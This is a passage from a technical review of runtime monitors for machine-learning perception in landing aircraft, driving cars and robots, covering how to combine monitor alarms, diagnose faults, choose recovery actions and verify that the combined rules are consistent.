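because the model may also be right on some images outside the scope. If $s$ is 0.90 and $q$ is 0.95, the model is right with a probability of at least 0.855. Independence isn't needed because $q$ already describes only in-scope images. Multiplying $s$ by a success rate measured on all images would lose this guarantee.

A newer method from another Fraunhofer group estimates a detector's reliability in each combination of operating conditions, then weights the estimates by how often each combination occurs to obtain an overall figure. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested it on road images with a YOLOv12 object detector. The detector found about 65% of the people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Because that count is so small, the method marks its 25% estimate for those conditions as highly uncertain.

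The method calculates those weights by multiplying separate beliefs about weather, time of day and other conditions, which again assumes independence. Suppose a valley road has fog on 20% of drives, and 20% of drives take place at dawn. Multiplying these gives fog at dawn on 4% of drives, but if all the fog comes at dawn, the true share is 20%. If the detection rate is 25% in those conditions and 65% otherwise, the overall rate is 57%, not the calculated 63%. Engineers can avoid this error by counting the combinations directly, if they have enough records.

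In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) update the confidence in a safety claim while a traffic cone detector is running. They evaluate only this one component and leave combinations of several to future work. Their method counts frames in which the detector misses at least half of the cones, and lowers the confidence sharply after any such frame. They chose a fast response over an exact probability, so engineers shouldn't multiply the result by calibrated confidences. They also assume that successive groups of ten frames are independent, although a hidden cone may stay hidden for more than ten frames. They tested the method in a simulator that supplied the true positions of the cones, which a car on the road would not have.

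### Predicting safety from camera images

More recent work from Ruchkin's group does use cameras, but predicts safety directly instead of combining monitors for separate assumptions. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained networks to estimate from a series of images whether a system will be safe a given number of frames later. They tested the networks on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane.

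For the physical car, calibration reduced one network's expected error from 0.280 to 0.075 when it predicted 90 frames ahead. Telling safe from unsafe cases was harder, and at that range the eight designs tested classified between 37% and 48% of the unsafe cases as safe. The calculated limits on the calibration error averaged 0.063 for this car, so a stated safety probability of 0.90 would typically mean a true value between about 0.84 and 0.96. These limits apply to the average over a group of similar predictions, not to a single image, and only while conditions resemble those in the validation data.

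*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) also describes a monitor that predicts safety directly, because unusual inputs don't always lead to violations. The monitor keeps learning during operation and adjusts its error limits as conditions change. In unfamiliar conditions, this helped it catch more violations and catch them earlier, but it also raised more false alarms.

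Direct prediction avoids the problem of dependence between assumptions, because the network learns from what happened to the whole system. However, it needs many examples of the system becoming unsafe. Mao and colleagues could let their small car leave its lane as often as they needed, but nobody can collect failed landings that way. A single probability of safety also does not show which assumption has failed, whereas separate monitors at least narrow the possibilities.

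## Resolving disagreements between monitors

Separate monitors help locate a fault only if engineers know how to interpret disagreements between them. If the runway detector's input monitor raises an alarm and the other two do not, it is unclear from the outputs whether anything is wrong, what is wrong, and what the aircraft should do.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish fault detection, which decides whether any fault is present, from fault identification, which works out what has failed. They leave the choice of response to the system's designers. On a landing aircraft, two monitors may both detect a fault but point to different causes, such as fog and a loose camera. If both causes require abandoning the landing, the pilot doesn't need to know which one is right until later. If one requires using a second camera and the other requires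 abandoning the landing, the system has to choose between them.

### Alarms that can all be right

Monitors contradict each other only if their outputs can't all be correct. When an aircraft with a scratched camera lens flies inside the approach cone, the operational design domain (ODD) monitor correctly accepts its position and the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor correctly rejects the image. The absence of an ODD alarm means only that position and attitude are within limits, so it shouldn't count against the OOD alarm.

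Two sources can contradict each other only if they report on the same thing. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) presents a monitor built for a model car that detects objects separately with a camera and a laser scanner. The monitor compares the two lists of objects, but only inside a region of interest that it calculates from the car's speed and steering angle. If an object in that region appears in only one list, at least one list is wrong.

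Comparing the detections of two sensors is fair only where both can detect the object, so Antonante and colleagues compare them only where their fields of view overlap. A contradiction is stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of correct detection, because both sensors may miss the same object.

### What a lone alarm means

The overlaps calculated earlier for the runway study show how often the detector was wrong after each pattern of alarms.

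| Monitors that raised an alarm | Share of all images | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor only | 5.9% | 39% |
| ODD monitor only | 13.5% | 19% |
| OOD monitor only | 13.1% | 18% |
| Two or three monitors | 8.3% | 30% |
| None | 59.2% | 18% |

An alarm from OMS alone roughly doubles the probability of an error. Errors were even more likely after a lone OMS alarm than when two or three monitors raised an alarm, but these groups contain only about 130 and 180 images, so the difference could be due to chance. The figures don't support using the number of alarms to measure how serious the problem is.

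As the earlier comparison showed, a lone ODD or OOD alarm is a weak indicator of this detector's errors on ordinary images. For the OOD monitor, the result was different on the corrupted images that Dario and colleagues tested. The next table covers images on which the OOD monitor raised an alarm and the OMS monitor did not. It omits the ODD monitor, which wasn't part of the corruption test.

| Test images | Detector wrong on all images | Detector wrong after an OOD alarm without an OMS alarm |
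|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 19% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 26% |
| Severe frosted blur | 41% | 39% |
| Severe defocus blur | 62% | 68% |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 82% | 89% |

The same pattern of alarms can mean a 19% or an 89% chance of error, depending on the condition of the image. Within each condition, the OOD alarm hardly separates wrong detections from right ones. It is useful because it responds to conditions in which the detector often fails, and it accounts for most of the error detection in those conditions.

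The noise results also show that a missing alarm doesn't mean the detector is right. In severe noise, the detector was wrong 89% of the time when the OMS monitor raised no alarm, compared with 36% when it raised one. This fits the earlier explanation that the OMS monitor has nothing to examine when the detector finds no runway.

The meaning of an alarm from only one monitor also depends on the model. *ReAP* (2026) combines a detector of present failures with a predictor of risk, and reports tests on two robot-control networks, OpenVLA and π0, which each attempted 150 tasks.

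| Alarms during the attempt | OpenVLA: failed attempts | π0: failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 of 47 | 38 of 39 |
| Predictor only | 17 of 24 | 4 of 5 |
| Detector only | 4 of 12 | 9 of 10 |
| Neither | 13 of 67 | 9 of 96 |

A lone alarm from the failure detector was usually false with OpenVLA but usually right with π0, though the π0 result comes from only ten attempts. Engineers therefore can't assume that a lone alarm means the same thing for a different model or for a retrained version of the same model.

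When errors become rarer, a monitor's alarms are less likely to be correct, even if the monitor behaves as before. The earlier calculation implies that if the detector were wrong on only 1% of images, a lone OMS alarm would mean a 2.5% chance of error instead of 39%.

### Inferring the cause from a pattern of alarms

Engineers can identify a fault by comparing the pattern of alarms with the pattern each possible fault would produce. Antonante and colleagues organise this comparison in a diagnostic graph, whose nodes represent failure modes, such as "the camera's list omits an obstacle", and relations between them. Some relations come from diagnostic tests, each linked to the failure modes that could make it fail. Others come from prior knowledge, such as the rule that a faulty output implies a fault in the module that produced it. An OOD monitor can serve as a test linked to a single failure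 mode.

The simplest method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results. If $f_i$ is 1 when failure mode $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, the system solves

$$\min \sum_i f_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in \text{scope}(t)} f_i \geq 1 \;\text{ for every failed test } t$$

along with the constraints from prior knowledge. The scope of a test is the set of failure modes linked to it. This version draws no conclusion from a passed test, because two detectors that miss the same obstacle will pass a comparison.

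The probabilistic method allows for false alarms as well. It assigns each fault a prior probability and each test a probability of responding. In the model that Antonante and colleagues use, a test passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass} \mid f) = \prod_{i \in \text{scope}(t)} (1 - d_i)^{f_i}\,(1 - a_i)^{1 - f_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the chance that the test responds to fault $i$ and $a_i$ the chance of a false alarm from it. The system then searches for the combination of faults that is most probable given all the results. Antonante and colleagues represent the calculation as a factor graph, a standard structure for multiplying many small probability tables.

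Suppose a landing aircraft gets its position from three sources: the camera-based detector, satellite navigation and inertial sensors. Three tests each compare one pair of sources. The camera-based position is wrong 5% of the time, the other two are each wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. Let $d = 0.9$ and $a = 0.01$ throughout.

| Failed comparisons | Smallest explanation | Most probable explanation | Probability that some source is wrong |
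|---|---|---|---|
| Camera–satellite and camera–inertial | camera | camera (99%) | 99% |
| Camera–satellite only | camera or satellite | no fault, a false alarm (78%) | 22% |
| All three | any two sources | camera alone (40%) | over 99% |

When both comparisons with the camera fail, the two methods agree. When only one fails, the smallest-set method produces a tie, while the probabilistic method gives "no fault" as the most probable explanation. A 22% chance of a wrong position is still far too high for a landing, so the system also needs the probabilities of the other explanations before it acts.

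The formula has a weakness when sources fail together. It gives a test a higher probability of failing when both of its sources are faulty than when only one is. But if both detectors miss the same animal, their lists match and the test passes. Engineers who expect shared failures need a separate probability for that case.

A third method trains a graph neural network on labelled examples. Each failure mode and each test result becomes a node, neighbouring nodes exchange numerical messages for several rounds, and the network then classifies each failure mode as present or absent. Engineers don't have to write down how the tests behave, but they can no longer trace how the network reached its answer.

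#### The driving experiments

Antonante and colleagues compared these methods in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored obstacle detection by camera, laser scanner and radar, and the program that merges the three results. Eighteen tests compared the outputs in pairs for missed or falsely detected obstacles, position errors above 2.5 metres and wrong classes. The ten types of scenario included an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys on the road. The team collected 1,650 sets of test results, 0.3 seconds apart, and used 165 for the final evaluation.

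Two simple rules were also included. One treats everything linked to a failed test as faulty. The other ranks the sensors by reliability and, when two conflict, treats the less reliable one as faulty. The camera ranks below the laser scanner, so this rule treats the camera as faulty whenever the two conflict.

| Method | Failure modes labelled correctly | Detects correctly whether any output is faulty | Detects correctly whether any module is faulty |
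|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 88.5% | 64.9% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 89.1% | 64.2% |
| Sensor ranking | 92.4% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The factor graph identified faults best, but a fixed ranking of sensors came within a percentage point of it. With so few test samples, that gap is weak evidence that the factor graph is better. The team also split the data at random, so some test samples came 0.3 seconds before or after a training sample, which favours the trained methods. High accuracy is easier to reach when most failure modes are absent most of the time. The factor graph had a reported precision of 85% and recall of 67%, so it missed a third of the faults.

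For detection alone, the simple rules did as well or better. Antonante and colleagues explain that the factor graph may treat a failed test as a false alarm, as in the second row of the aircraft example. The factor graph's results in the last two columns are also inconsistent. In the labelled data, a module counts as faulty exactly when any of its outputs is, so both columns have the same right answer for every sample. The factor graph's scores differ by more than 23 percentage points, so it must have given different answers on at least that share of samples.

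This suggests that any failed test could trigger a cautious first response, and the factor graph could then help choose a more specific one. The factor graph took 0.8 milliseconds on average, so speed is not an obstacle.

#### When the pattern can't settle the cause

Some faults produce identical patterns of test results, so no algorithm can tell them apart. Antonante and colleagues call a system $\kappa$-diagnosable if it can always identify the faults correctly when at most $\kappa$ are present. Their driving system is 5-diagnosable if every test fails exactly when something in its scope is faulty. It is only 3-diagnosable if a test may also pass when everything in its scope is faulty, and 0-diagnosable if a test may pass whenever any fault is present. The method that picks the smallest explanation used that last assumption, so it is not guaranteed to identify faults correctly, even though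 it did well in the experiment.

An extra test can separate causes that look alike. After an OOD alarm, the runway system could run the same input monitor on a second camera. Fog should set off both monitors, while a defective camera should set off only one. The aircraft's movement may also help. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) proposes predicting what the perception system would output under each possible fault, and using the control inputs to make faults easier to tell apart. On an approach, a small turn should shift the runway in the image by a predictable amount but leave dirt on the lens in the same place.

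A fault in one component can also set off alarms in every component that depends on it. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes driverless shuttles that use a graph of such dependencies. When the localisation system fails, the software immediately marks the perception system's diagnoses to be ignored. This directs engineers to the origin of the fault. Using the same rule to choose actions would be dangerous, however, because perception may have an unrelated fault at the same time.

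### Choosing between recovery actions

A landing aircraft might respond to an alarm by repairing the image, switching to a backup sensor, handing control to the pilot or abandoning the landing. The choice depends on the cause of the alarm and the time available. Ferreira and colleagues describe methods for repairing haze, noise, water drops and damaged blocks of pixels, but the system must know which defect is present to use them. A repaired image also needs checking again, because the repair network may have removed the signs of a problem without making the runway easier to locate. A backup sensor avoids that difficulty but may be affected by the same weather. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing over control can be hazardous when the pilot has to react fast.

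The system can take some of these actions at once, such as switching cameras and alerting the pilot. It cannot both continue the descent and climb away, so it needs a rule for choosing between them.

With a fixed priority, engineers rank the alarms in advance and the system follows the highest-ranked one that goes off. An ODD alarm might always lead to a go-around, even if an OOD alarm calls for switching to a second camera. The rule is quick, and engineers can review every case before the aircraft flies. But the ranking stays the same in all circumstances, and a camera switch that makes sense three miles out may waste the last seconds before touchdown.

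Another rule is to take the most cautious of the proposed actions. This works well if one action is at least as safe as the others whatever the cause. A go-around comes close to meeting this condition when the aircraft is far from the runway and has enough fuel, and there is no other traffic.

On a motorway, there may be no action that is safe whichever monitor is right. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second with a van 30 metres behind it at the same speed. The camera detects an obstacle ahead and the radar does not. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 56 metres, which gives the van 86 metres to stop. A van driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 135 metres, so the van hits the car. If the obstacle is real, continuing is worse than braking. The next table assigns invented harm scores to three actions.

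| Action | Obstacle is real | Obstacle is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down gently | 40 | 3 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 10 |

No action has the lowest score in both columns, so none is the most cautious in every case. Hard braking has the mildest worst outcome, but a car that always chose it for that reason would brake hard at every false alarm and cause a collision each time. Aslam and colleagues conclude more generally that future driving systems must be able to keep operating after a fault, because a safe state may be out of reach at motorway speed and there may be no driver to take over.

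The remaining option is to choose the action with the lowest expected harm. If $P(c \mid \text{alarms})$ is the probability of cause $c$ given the alarms and $H(a, c)$ the harm of action $a$ under that cause, the system chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_c P(c \mid \text{alarms})\, H(a, c)$$

With the scores above, the car should continue if the probability that the obstacle is real is below about 5%, slow down gently between 5% and 19%, and brake hard above 19%. The system only needs to estimate this probability well enough to tell which of the three ranges it falls in, so it can act without first settling the disagreement between camera and radar.

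The rule depends on harm scores that people will dispute and on probabilities that may be wrong. *RESCUE* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robots and judges each alarm together with the action it triggers. An alarm is useful if an effective action is still available and acting is better than continuing, given how common failures are and how severe each mistake would be. The paper compares only continuing and one scripted recovery, in simulation, and uses assumed values for the severity of mistakes.

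Suppose that using a wrong detection from the runway detector does 50 times as much harm as a needless go-around. Abandoning the approach is then the better choice whenever the chance of an error exceeds 2%. In the runway study, the chance was at least 18% after every pattern of alarms, including no alarm at all, so under this rule the aircraft would never use the detector, however disagreements between monitors were resolved. If the detector were wrong on 1% of images and the patterns were otherwise unchanged, a lone OMS alarm (2.5% chance of error) would justify a go-around, but a lone OOD alarm (0.8%) would not. The ODD monitor stays outside the calculation because the system has to obey the specification whatever the expected harm.

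Engineers can combine the advantages of a fixed rule and of minimizing expected harm by calculating the action for each case in advance and storing it in a table. Three monitors can produce eight patterns of alarms, so with three ranges of distance to the runway, the table has 24 entries, few enough to review by hand.

They also need to test whether the chosen action helps. *Dual Stress* (2026) reports such a test for a navigation monitor. The researchers replayed 85 simulated scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which avoided the collision in 82. They had not yet tested braking at moments without an alarm in the same scenarios, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the monitor's timing.

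### Alarms that arrive at different times

Two monitors that respond to the same fault may raise their alarms on different frames, for example because one reads satellite positions once a second while the other processes ten images in that time. A rule that compares their outputs frame by frame could treat this delay as a disagreement. Antonante and colleagues pair the outputs that are closest in time. When they compare successive detections of a moving obstacle, they first shift its earlier position by the distance it should have travelled. A system can also hold each alarm for a short period, at least as long as the slowest monitor's delay, before counting the other monitors as having found nothing.

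Monitors may also cover different periods by design. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes separate monitors for the present, the near past and the near future. The present monitor checks the current output against its limits. The near-past monitor checks for behaviour that only shows over several cycles, such as an oscillating output, and the near-future monitor extends the current trend.

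For the runway system, suppose the vertical path angle has steepened from 3.0 to 3.5 degrees over five seconds. The limit is 3.8 degrees, so the present-time monitor correctly accepts the position, while a near-future monitor correctly predicts a violation in three seconds if the trend continues. The pilot may correct the path before then, so it makes sense to use the prediction for steps that are easy to reverse, such as alerting the pilot or starting a backup sensor, and to leave the go-around to the present-time alarm.

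Kaakai and Raffi reported results only for present-time monitors, which checked photographs of welds in a Renault factory for blur and abnormal brightness. On 11,000 images, the monitors detected 90% to 100% of the degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, but 21% to 32% of their alarms were false.

#### Waiting for confirmation

A persistence rule acts only when an alarm lasts for several frames. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single wrong prediction seldom causes a disaster, because engineers design safety-critical systems so that no single failure can cause one. Persistent errors are more dangerous, since another part of the system may fail while they last.

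The benefit of waiting depends on how false alarms cluster. The table uses the earlier approach of 770 images, ten per second, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. "Independent" means that a false alarm on one image does not affect the chance of one on the next. "Clustered" means that each false alarm has an even chance of continuing on the next image, with the same overall rate.

| Consecutive alarms required | Needless go-arounds, independent | Needless go-arounds, clustered | Added delay | Distance flown at 70 m/s |
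|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 32% | none | none |
| 2 | 0.08% | 18% | 0.1 s | 7 m |
| 5 | almost none | 2.4% | 0.4 s | 28 m |

Waiting for a second frame to confirm an alarm removes nearly all the needless go-arounds if false alarms are independent from frame to frame, but less than half if they cluster. For example, an unfamiliar airport could set off the OOD monitor on every frame, and waiting for more frames would not remove that false alarm.

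Waiting for several alarms in a row also delays the response to real faults. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of raising an alarm on each frame during a lasting fault, it takes about ten frames on average to produce five alarms in a row. Requiring alarms on any three of the last five frames tolerates missed frames better. Engineers can set the requirement separately for each monitor, with a longer wait for a camera defect detected three miles out than for a sudden jump in the computed position close to the ground.

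The time left also changes which actions are possible. The runway detector's range ends 0.08 nautical miles from the runway, a distance an aircraft at 70 metres per second covers in about two seconds. If a pilot needs eight seconds to take over safely, the system can no longer hand over control safely in the last 560 metres, even if that was the best response to the same alarm a minute earlier.

#### When an alarm stops

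Antonante and colleagues simulated a deer crossing the road in front of a car. The radar detected the deer, but the camera didn't. The factor graph correctly identified the camera as the faulty sensor 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was moving at 8.4 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. In ten runs with different light and weather, the warning came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

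Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the laser scanner's. The scanner also failed to detect it, so the camera and scanner outputs both showed an empty road and the alarm stopped. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again. A car that returned to its earlier speed as soon as its monitors agreed would have accelerated towards the deer.

The system should therefore keep an alarm active until it has positive evidence that the cause is gone. In the deer example, that would mean a view of the same stretch of road from a sensor that had previously detected the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest a similar improvement, in which the test would consider that an obstacle is unlikely to have vanished just because it left a sensor's field of view.

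## Verifying that the combined decisions are consistent

Rules that make sense individually can contradict each other when combined. Suppose a landing system switches to a backup sensor when the image is unusual, and abandons the landing when the detector's activations are abnormal. Neither rule covers an image that triggers both alarms. Engineers can find such cases before flight by breaking consistency down into properties they can check.

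| Property | Example of a violation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Every threat and every region has an owner | No working monitor covers fog | Compare the threat list with test results, and the regions' limits with the specification |
| No alarm pattern triggers incompatible actions | One rule brakes while another accelerates | Search all reachable states |
| An extra alarm never leads to a less cautious action | A second alarm turns a go-around into a sensor switch | Compare all patterns that differ by one alarm |
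| The order in which alarms arrive doesn't change the result | The slower of two monitors determines the action | Replay the alarms in every order |
| Monitors with the same duty agree within a stated rate | Two fog monitors differ on 5% of images when the limit is 0.1% | Test on independent inputs |

Engineers can check written rules exhaustively, but they can only estimate from tests how often learned monitors agree.

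The ownership check should confirm that every row has a test result as well as a named owner. In the runway detector's threat table, only two of the nine owners met the requirement at every severity tested.

### Eight alarm patterns and twelve comparisons

Take the three runway monitors and three actions in order of increasing caution: continue with the camera, switch to the backup sensor, or go around. This order assumes a situation in which a go-around is safe. Let $c(A)$ be the caution level of the action for a set of alarms $A$, from 0 for continuing to 2 for a go-around. The extra-alarm rule is then

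$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; c(A) \leq c(B)$$

Suppose the engineers give the out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm the highest priority because they reason that a bad image explains any other alarm, and they respond to it with the backup sensor. Without an OOD alarm, an alarm from the operational design domain (ODD) monitor or the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor leads to a go-around. Three monitors produce eight alarm patterns, and 12 pairs of patterns differ by a single alarm. The engineers only need to compare these 12 pairs, because they can build every larger set of alarms by adding one at a time.

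| Alarms already active | Alarm added | Action before | Action after | Rule kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ODD | continue | go around | yes |
| None | OOD | continue | backup sensor | yes |
| None | OMS | continue | go around | yes |
| ODD | OOD | go around | backup sensor | **no** |
| ODD | OMS | go around | go around | yes |
| OOD | ODD | backup sensor | backup sensor | yes |
| OOD | OMS | backup sensor | backup sensor | yes |
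| OMS | ODD | go around | go around | yes |
| OMS | OOD | go around | backup sensor | **no** |
| ODD and OOD | OMS | backup sensor | backup sensor | yes |
| ODD and OMS | OOD | go around | backup sensor | **no** |
| OOD and OMS | ODD | backup sensor | backup sensor | yes |

One plausible priority rule violates the property in three cases. In two of them, an aircraft outside the approach cone would continue its landing because its camera image also looked strange.

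The simplest repair is to give each pattern the most cautious action that any of its subsets calls for:

$$c^*(B) = \max_{A \subseteq B} c(A)$$

The repaired table is the least cautious one that satisfies the rule while keeping every entry at least as cautious as before. The alarm frequencies from the runway study show how often the repair would make the system more cautious on uncorrupted images.

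| Alarms | Share of images | Original action | Repaired action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | continue | continue |
| OOD | 13.1% | backup sensor | backup sensor |
| OMS | 5.9% | go around | go around |
| ODD | 13.5% | go around | go around |
| OOD and OMS | 1.3% | backup sensor | **go around** |
| ODD and OOD | 3.6% | backup sensor | **go around** |
| ODD and OMS | 2.3% | go around | go around |
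| All three | 1.1% | backup sensor | **go around** |

The share of images that call for a go-around rises from 21.7% to 27.7%. The engineers could instead use the backup sensor for a lone OMS alarm and keep using it when OOD and OMS alarm together. They would still have to raise the action for the two patterns that include an ODD alarm, because the specification requires the aircraft to leave the approach. The table would then satisfy the rule with go-arounds on only 20.5% of images. The comparison shows that entries contradict each other but not which one is wrong, so the hazard analysis has to determine whether the backup sensor is a safe response to a misread image.

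In the runway results, the detector was wrong on 39% of images after a lone OMS alarm and on about 38% when the OOD monitor raised an alarm too, although the second figure comes from only about 29 images. These results don't support the objection to the extra-alarm rule that a second alarm may be reassuring because it gives the first a harmless explanation. The rule does fail where engineers can't rank the actions by caution, as with hard braking on a motorway, so they have to restrict it to situations where they can.

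Eight patterns with three possible actions each allow 6,561 tables, of which only 168 satisfy the rule. Checking a table for $n$ monitors requires comparing $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ pairs of patterns. For 20 monitors, that is about 10.5 million pairs, which a computer can compare in seconds. Engineers should also include the case in which a monitor returns nothing, for example because its sensor has failed. If they rank "no output" between acceptance and alarm, three monitors produce 27 patterns and 54 pairs. The rule then also ensures that the system is at least as cautious when a monitor returns nothing as when that monitor accepts.

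### The order of arrival

The original table has a second flaw. The same fault in the same image leads to different actions, depending on which monitor finishes its calculation first. If the OMS alarm comes first, the aircraft goes around, and the later OOD alarm changes nothing because a pilot who has begun a go-around won't resume the landing when another alarm arrives. If the OOD alarm comes first, the aircraft switches to its backup sensor, and the later OMS alarm changes nothing.

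The repaired table removes this dependence as long as alarms stay active once raised. Each new alarm then adds to the set of active alarms, the action never becomes less cautious, and the system ends at the table entry for the full set, whatever order the alarms were raised in. Other parts of the software can reintroduce the problem, for instance by ignoring new alarms while the system switches sensors. Three monitors that each raise at most one alarm can produce 15 different sequences, so engineers can replay all of them through the real software and compare the final actions of sequences that contain the same alarms.

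### Deriving rules one by one and checking them together

A single table gives every pattern exactly one action, so it can't trigger two incompatible ones. In larger systems, engineers often write a separate rule for each hazard, with its own condition and action. A car might have one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to accelerate when the car behind is too close. Each rule is reasonable, but in dense traffic both apply at once.

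Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018), in *SMOF*, present a method for deriving such rules from a hazard analysis with the help of formal verification. SMOF stands for Safety Monitoring Framework, and researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, developed it for autonomous robots. The method has these steps:

1. Identify hazards and turn each one that a monitor could prevent into an invariant, a condition that must always hold.
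2. Describe what the monitor can observe and which interventions it can make, such as braking.
3. Mark the warning states, from which the system could break the invariant in one step.
4. Search for a set of rules that assigns interventions to the warning states and keeps the invariant true.
5. Combine the rules for all the invariants and check them for conflicts.

*Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the method with a robot arm on a moving platform. The arm must be folded whenever the platform travels faster than a limit $V_0$. The model has six states, which combine three speed ranges (low, just below the limit, and above the limit) with two arm positions (folded and extended). The state with the arm extended above the limit is catastrophic, and three others are warning states.

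Braking whenever the speed came close to the limit would be safe, but the platform could never travel fast, even with its arm folded. SMOF therefore also requires permissiveness, meaning that every non-catastrophic state must remain reachable from every other. With a second intervention that locks the arm, the search finds a solution. The monitor brakes if the arm is extended and the speed is just below the limit, and locks the arm if it is folded and the speed is in either of the upper ranges.

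A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, tests each candidate set of rules. In the notation it uses, the two requirements are

$$\text{AG}\,\neg\,\text{catastrophe}, \qquad \text{AG}\,\text{EF}\,s \;\text{ for every non-catastrophic state } s$$

where AG means "in every reachable state" and EF means "it is possible to reach".

Rules that pass separately may still fail together, so the last step joins the models. Engineers first link variables that describe the same quantity. One invariant may divide speed into three ranges and another only into moving and stationary, and the joint model needs ranges that fit both. When any rule triggers an intervention, the joint model applies its effect everywhere. The engineers list the pairs of interventions that must never occur together, and the model checker tests a formula such as

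$$\text{AG}\,\neg(\text{brake} \land \text{accelerate})$$

It also tests permissiveness again, because one rule's intervention may block states that the robot needs under another.

Masson and colleagues report a case study on a factory robot with an arm on a mobile platform. The hazard analysis produced 13 invariants and 100 lines with non-zero severity, and the monitor could enforce seven of the invariants. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists two further applications, to an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

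The airport robot measures the lights along a runway with a sensor on an arm. It has to drive close to the lamps without hitting them, so a rule that stops it near every obstacle would make it useless. The engineers instead added an intervention that only prevents it from turning further towards a lamp. With a simple model of the obstacle's position, which had 16 warning states, the search found a solution. A more realistic model that allowed for several obstacles at once had 94 warning states. The full search of this model took too long, and a faster version ran for four minutes without finding a solution. The engineers then wrote the rules by hand, based on the simple model, and the model checker confirmed that they were safe and permissive. The joint check of the robot's four invariants found no conflicts.

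In some states of the airport robot, both interventions are active at once because a full stop alone wouldn't prevent a collision with a lamp closer than the braking distance. Two simultaneous actions can therefore be consistent, and the check finds only conflicts that contradict the model or appear on the engineers' list.

For the runway system, the method would treat each monitor's alarm as an input that may change at any moment. The model checker could then show that no sequence of alarms leads to incompatible actions, but not that the alarms are correct. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors often assume that the perception system represents the world correctly, and a proof about the rules depends on the same assumption.

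A proof about one monitor does not cover the whole system. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an architecture in which a separate safety system supervises a robot whose own software may be unverified. The paper formally verifies the safety function that intervenes, but acknowledges that its claims are limited because it has no formal account of how the safety of the whole system follows from the interaction of its parts.

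### Monitors that hold back or change data

Some monitors intervene instead of only raising alarms. A run-time enforcer, for example, receives a stream of events, such as messages to an autopilot, and releases only as much of it as satisfies a given property. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty et al., 2022) studies systems with several enforcers. Each enforcer releases the longest initial part of the stream that satisfies its property, holds back the rest until more events arrive, and never changes or withdraws what it has released.

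Two such enforcers in series do not, in general, enforce both properties. Suppose one enforcer releases messages only in complete pairs of a position and its error estimate, and the other releases them only in groups of three. The table shows how many messages reach the autopilot.

| Messages received | Pairs first, then threes | Threes first, then pairs | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
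| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

After four messages, the first arrangement has released three, which breaks the rule about pairs, and the second has released two, which breaks the rule about threes. In the parallel arrangement, both enforcers receive the original stream, and the system releases messages only when both would release everything received so far. Pinisetty and colleagues proved that this scheme enforces both properties if a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can check each one.

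They also proved that enforcers work in series if the first one enforces a safety property, which in this field means a property that no later event can restore once the stream has broken it. Let $E_\varphi$ be the enforcer for property $\varphi$ and $\sigma$ the stream of events. If $\varphi_1$ is a safety property, then

$$E_{\varphi_2}(E_{\varphi_1}(\sigma)) = E_{\varphi_1 \cap \varphi_2}(\sigma)$$

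so the series gives the same result as a single enforcer for both properties. An example of a safety property is that no message may pass after the aircraft has left the detector's range. Suppose the aircraft leaves the range after a position message but before its error estimate. If the range check comes first, it blocks the estimate, and the pair rule then holds back the lone position. In the reverse order, the pair rule releases both messages, the range check blocks the second, and the autopilot receives a position without an error estimate.

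This matters for the runway system only if its monitors do more than accept or reject single images. A filter that removes haze, for instance, changes the image that later monitors examine. Engineers then have to specify whether the OOD monitor receives the original image, the repaired image, or both, and test that arrangement.

### Gaps and overlaps between regions

If each monitor's region has numerical limits, engineers can check exactly for gaps and overlaps. Suppose one monitor covers distances from 1 to 3 nautical miles at roll angles within 10 degrees either way, and another covers distances from 0.08 to 1 nautical mile at roll angles within 5 degrees. The ODD allows roll angles within 10 degrees at all distances. Neither monitor covers an aircraft half a nautical mile out with a roll angle of 8 degrees, even though their distance ranges together cover all permitted distances and their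 roll ranges cover all permitted roll angles.

Engineers can find such gaps by dividing each axis at every limit and testing one point in each resulting cell. This example has two distance intervals and three roll intervals, which make six cells, two of which have no monitor. Engineers should also test the borders between cells. If one region requires a distance of more than 1 mile and the next requires less than 1 mile, neither covers exactly 1 mile.

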